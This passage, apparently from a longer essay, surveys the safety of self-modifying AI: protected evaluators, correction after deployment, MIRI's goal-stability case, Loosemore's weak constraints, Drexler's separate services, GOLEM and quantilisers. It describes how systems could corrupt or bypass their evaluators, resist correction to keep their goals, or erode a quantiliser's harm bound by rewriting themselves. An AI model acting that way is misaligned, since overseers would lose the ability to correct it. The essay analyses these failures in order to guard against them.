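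Some hybrids allow an exact check on one part. AlphaProof's proof checker, for example, rejects a false proof whatever the network suggests. But a hybrid may also be able to change itself at several levels, for instance by editing both its rules and the program that edits them. *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming* (2009) points out that more levels make a system more flexible, but less stable and harder to analyse. A reviewer of such a system has to consider both what a change does now and what further changes it will lead to.

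### The case for a protected evaluator

These checks all depend on the evaluator. If a bad change gets into the route planner, later tests may still catch it, but a bad change to the evaluator weakens every later test. Suppose the evaluator rejects 90% of harmful changes, so 10 in every 100 get through. If one of those 10 lowers the rejection rate to 50%, then 50 of the next 100 harmful changes get through, and some of those may lower it further.

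Engineers have to put the evaluator out of the system's reach, because none of the four designs does this by itself. They can, for example, run the tests on a separate computer that the system has no permission to change. An explicit maximiser is the most likely to plan a way past weak protection if its utility depends on the score that the evaluator reports. It has much less to gain from a false score if its utility depends on the parcels themselves. Rules and networks can get past the evaluator without planning, as EURISKO's H59 did.

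Locking some of the code, as Lenat eventually did in EURISKO, isn't enough if the system can still alter the records that the scoring code uses, so the system must also be unable to write to the logs, test data or sensors. The tests must cover every property people want to keep, including safety, because recent agents have become less safe while their skill scores rose.

A fixed evaluator keeps its mistakes, and its old scores can become wrong when the rules change. Allowing people, but not the system, to change the evaluator would let them correct it. However, this also makes them part of the evaluator, and a capable system might then raise its score by influencing them.

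### Correcting the system afterwards

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates this problem with an imaginary machine that brings about whatever its user asks for. The machine has a regret button and assigns a huge negative value to any future in which the user presses it. In one future, a burning beam falls and kills the user as he reaches for the button, and this future scores well because he never presses it. The designer wanted the machine to avoid giving people cause for regret, but its utility function also rewards it for stopping them from expressing regret.

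A maximiser may resist correction to preserve its current goals, even if its utility function doesn't mention correction. If its managers can still edit that function, one edit would redirect all its later choices.

Sets of rules usually have no such reason to resist an edit. The hard part is working out which rules to change, as Digital Equipment Corporation's engineers found with XCON. Retraining can correct a network, but it may change other behaviour unintentionally, or suppress the fault only in situations like the training examples.

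People can often control a hybrid, such as a language-model agent, just by restoring an earlier version that passes the current tests. Regularly restoring an earlier version also limits how far small errors can grow in an agent that optimises imperfectly. But people need a copy that the system can't alter, and restoring it won't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending out private files.

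### MIRI's case for a stated goal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, concluded from these difficulties that if people can't count on correcting a system once it has improved itself, they need to give it the right goal beforehand and make sure that the goal persists. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) wrote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that this may be the only lasting solution.

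In the blog post *Chinese Parent Theorem* (Goertzel, 2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel quotes Yudkowsky's description of what a proof of persistence would cover. The proof would show that the AI tries to maximise a certain function, given its beliefs, and that it preserves this whole property whenever it modifies itself. It would concern the AI's reasoning, and couldn't guarantee good results in the outside world.

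Muehlhauser and Helm dealt with the other half of the problem, choosing the function. They imagined an unstoppable genie that will enforce one set of moral principles throughout the universe forever, exactly as stated. Told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat a single pleasant experience. Told to minimise human suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. Told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, because that is easier than giving them what they want now.

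They didn't think hand-written rules would do any better. Rules can conflict, or fail to cover a situation, and even a single rule can be impossible to follow. A robot that must never harm a person has no permitted action if every option, including doing nothing, will harm someone. They suggested basing the goal on what people would prefer under ideal conditions, but they had no utility function to offer.

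MIRI's position therefore requires designers to do two difficult things, which are to specify a goal without serious mistakes and to make it persist when the system changes itself. Succeeding at only one could be dangerous. If a goal contains a serious mistake, it is worse for it to persist than to drift, because people lose the chance to fix it.

Language models have weakened part of the case made by MIRI's supporters, who argued that programmers have to write the goal before the AI is intelligent enough to understand what they mean by it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* observes that current systems begin by training on a vast amount of human writing, so they plausibly acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. A developer could use those concepts without defining them in code. The paper also accepts that a system can know what honesty is without being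 motivated by it, so developers still have to connect the concept to the system's choices and keep it connected through later changes.

### Loosemore's weak constraints

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College, thought that MIRI's fears applied to only one kind of machine, which he calls Canonical Logical AI in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). In this design, symbols with clear meanings combine into statements about the world, and a goal system maximises expected utility. His alternative is Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, in which a great many simple elements adjust to one another until they settle into a state that satisfies most of the constraints between them. Each constraint is weak, meaning that others can outweigh it. The system's motives work in the same way, so it has no single goal statement that one mistake could ruin.

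A majority vote among several constraints can be much more reliable than a single constraint. Suppose eleven equally strong constraints bear on whether the robot should carry out a plan, and the majority decides. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about three times in 10,000, compared with 1,000 times for a single constraint. But if all eleven came from the same training data and share its gaps, they can be wrong together, and the majority may be no more reliable than one constraint.

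Loosemore's other argument is about the nanny in his title, an AI told to make people happy that decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip and carries on when its programmers protest. He argues that such an AI would have to know that its reasoning is fallible, since its concepts are vague and its computing power is limited, yet treat its conclusion as beyond question. He doubts that anything with such a contradiction in its design could become superintelligent. He thinks it would more probably detect the flaw and rewrite itself as a swarm system, with well-protected code for checking its plans against its programmers' intentions.

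Readers of Loosemore's longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, disputed this. One asked why a machine programmed to maximise a quantity, B001, would switch to B002 after learning that its programmers had meant B002. The machine can accept that any of its beliefs may be wrong, and that people hate the drip, without changing its goal. Everitt and colleagues' theorem supports the critics, because a realistic agent would judge the switch by B001 and refuse it.

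Loosemore answered that his critics were repeating the argument he was trying to refute. The frightening scenarios are supposed to happen even when the engineers have done their best, and he thought competent engineers would give the checking code the last word. Another reader replied that the check works only if the AI can explain its plans in terms people understand. The AI must also distinguish offering people a choice from forcing or manipulating them, and draw that line where people would. Loosemore expected a swarm system to do this without special programming, because its concept of manipulation would be connected to deception, deception to harm, and harm to unfriendliness. This assumes that the connections already encode what people want, which his critics doubted.

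Loosemore conceded that nobody had built a general AI of this kind, and offered the world's seven billion people as working examples. A reader pointed out that some of them commit murder. People may also owe their stability to features that the machine would lack, a common weakness of arguments from biology. Among existing machines, trained neural networks are the closest to Loosemore's design, and some of them, such as Pomerleau's driving network, have been brittle.

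His general approach had support elsewhere. Although Sotala was at MIRI, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the field's proposals and rated human-like architectures as one of the two most promising in the long term. The other was value learning, in which a machine learns what people value. But a swarm system would be as hard to inspect as a trained network, so if it rewrote itself, nobody could tell whether the constraints that protect people had weakened.

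### Drexler's separate services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler questions whether an advanced AI would need to modify itself at all. He treats AI systems as products of research and development. Each provides a service, such as translating text or designing a machine part, and some services develop new ones. He calls the whole collection comprehensive AI services. The collection could improve very quickly because AI would be automating AI research, but the improvement would take place in the development process, so a finished service wouldn't have to alter its own code.

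In the warehouse, one service would write a new route planner, another would test it, and the managers would decide whether to install it. The robot would keep using the old planner until they installed the new one. It would take no part in the testing, so it would have no access to the evaluator, and the managers could correct a mistake by reinstalling the old planner.

Drexler stresses the difference between learning and competence. A robot can be excellent at finding routes without being able to learn new skills while it works. He also argues that a collection of services is not the same as one large maximiser, even if each service can be described as a rational agent. A translation program could have consistent preferences about translations and no preferences about anything else.

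People might build self-modifying agents anyway. Drexler responds that such agents become less useful as services improve, and that they would probably appear in a world that already had very capable services, some of which could help control them. Recent systems only partly match his proposal. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its agents from outside, as he would recommend, but the agents still rewrite their own code.

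Drexler claims only that his approach mitigates the difficulty of controlling general agents. He writes that services could help somebody build a dangerous agent, and that researchers need to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging. If services write, test and install other services with little human attention, the collection is modifying itself even though no single service is. People would then have to ask the five questions about the whole collection. Thousands of services together could be as unpredictable as thousands of rules, even if each service has a clear, narrow aim.

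### GOLEM

Goertzel was willing to let an AI rewrite most of itself, but wanted to fix the parts that choose the rewrites. Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, presents a design of this kind, whose name stands for Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture. It can fit around many different AI systems. His 2010 post describes the parts of a similar design:

1. A searcher looks for new programs that could run the system.
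2. A predictor estimates which futures each program would lead to.
3. A goal evaluator outside the system scores those futures, including the state of the system's own code.
4. A fixed metaprogram installs the program with the highest expected score.

The metaprogram can also replace the searcher and the predictor with better ones. A fixed tester compares predictors by checking how well each would have predicted the events in the system's records. If the current predictor gets 80 of 100 past trips right and a new one gets 90, the new one replaces it.

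In this unusual hybrid, the metaprogram chooses as an explicit maximiser would, but the program it installs could be a set of heuristics with no utility function. The system can therefore use whatever method works while its goal remains stated in one place.

The goal has to include preserving the arrangement. Goertzel conjectured that such a system would then provably keep its goal, as long as the evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. He had started a proof but not finished it. A reader objected that the first thing to prove was that the system wouldn't give itself a perfect score. Goertzel replied that it could do so only by changing the evaluator or the fixed structure, so a proof that both persist would rule it out.

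The goal must also give enough weight to preserving the structure. Suppose a rewrite would raise the score by 10 but has a 1% chance of destroying the evaluator. If the goal subtracts 500 for losing the evaluator, the expected loss is 5, which is less than the gain, so the metaprogram accepts the rewrite.

The tester's predictions may also be wrong, because it can only use past events, while a new program may put the robot in situations that have never occurred. Searching through many programs makes this problem worse, because it favours programs that the predictor overrates. If 1,000 programs are equally good and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of one point, the program with the highest predicted score will look about 3.2 points better than it is.

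Goertzel thought the evaluator was the hardest part. If engineers built it the same way as the rest, it would need its own evaluator, and the series would eventually have to end in a person or fixed code. The evaluator also has to apply the goal to a changing world while keeping to the goal's original spirit, and people disagree about what that is. He suggested basing it on humanity's combined views as one option. Those views would change as people lived with the AI, so he expected the goals to change too.

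In his later paper *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) looks for higher-level goals that would either keep a self-modifying system's goals stable or moderate how they change.

### Quantilisers

GOLEM still depends on having a good goal, since its metaprogram always takes the program with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design that tolerates mistakes in the utility function by optimising less. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market. If its utility function ignores whether it causes a crash, a maximiser might cause one. Taylor's quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action if the system behaved in some ordinary way, for instance by imitating people. It ranks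 the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution and picks from that fraction at random.

Suppose the base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans for moving parcels, with time savings spread evenly between 0 and 10 minutes. The fastest plan does $10,000 of damage that the utility function doesn't count, and the others do none.

| How the robot chooses | Average minutes saved | Chance of the harmful plan | Average damage |
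|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 5 | 0.1% | $10 |
| Quantiliser, *q* = 10% | 9.5 | 1% | $100 |
| Quantiliser, *q* = 1% | 9.95 | 10% | $1,000 |
| Maximiser | 10 | 100% | $10,000 |

The 10% quantiliser gains nearly as much time as the maximiser and does a hundredth of the damage. The general bound is

$$\text{expected harm}_{\text{quantiliser}} \le \frac{1}{q}\times \text{expected harm}_{\text{base}}$$

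The bound holds because keeping only a fraction *q* of the distribution can make an action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. No one has to know which actions are harmful, but harm must be rare in the base distribution. The forum post *When to use quantilization* explains why this assumption may be reasonable. A teacher may forget to include some failures in a reward function, but is unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

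The bound applies to one choice at a time. If a disaster takes three steps, and a 10% quantiliser chooses each step separately, the sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. Quantilising over complete plans avoids this, but a plan that covers months of work is hard to write down or imitate.

Self-modification can remove the bound altogether. In the example, lowering *q* from 10% to 1% saves another 0.45 minutes a trip, so the change scores higher on the utility function even though it allows ten times as much damage. If the robot treats rewriting itself as one more action, the quantiliser restrains it at first. Suppose one plan in a million in the base distribution would turn the robot into a maximiser. Each time a 10% quantiliser chooses, it has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking that plan. But over 100,000 choices, the chance that the robot has become a maximiser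 can reach 63%.

The bound can also disappear without any such plan. Suppose the robot regularly updates its base distribution by learning from its own recent behaviour. At first it picks from the best 10% of what people do. After one update it picks from the best 10% of those actions, which is the best 1% of what people do, and after two more updates it picks from the best 0.01%. Each round uses the same seemingly cautious procedure, but the harm can now be 10,000 times what it was in the original distribution.

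The limit holds only if people keep *q* and the base distribution where the robot can't change them, and take the base distribution from human behaviour instead of the robot's own. They would also have to watch what the robot builds, because the limit covers how often it will choose to write a program for another machine, but not what that program does once it is running.
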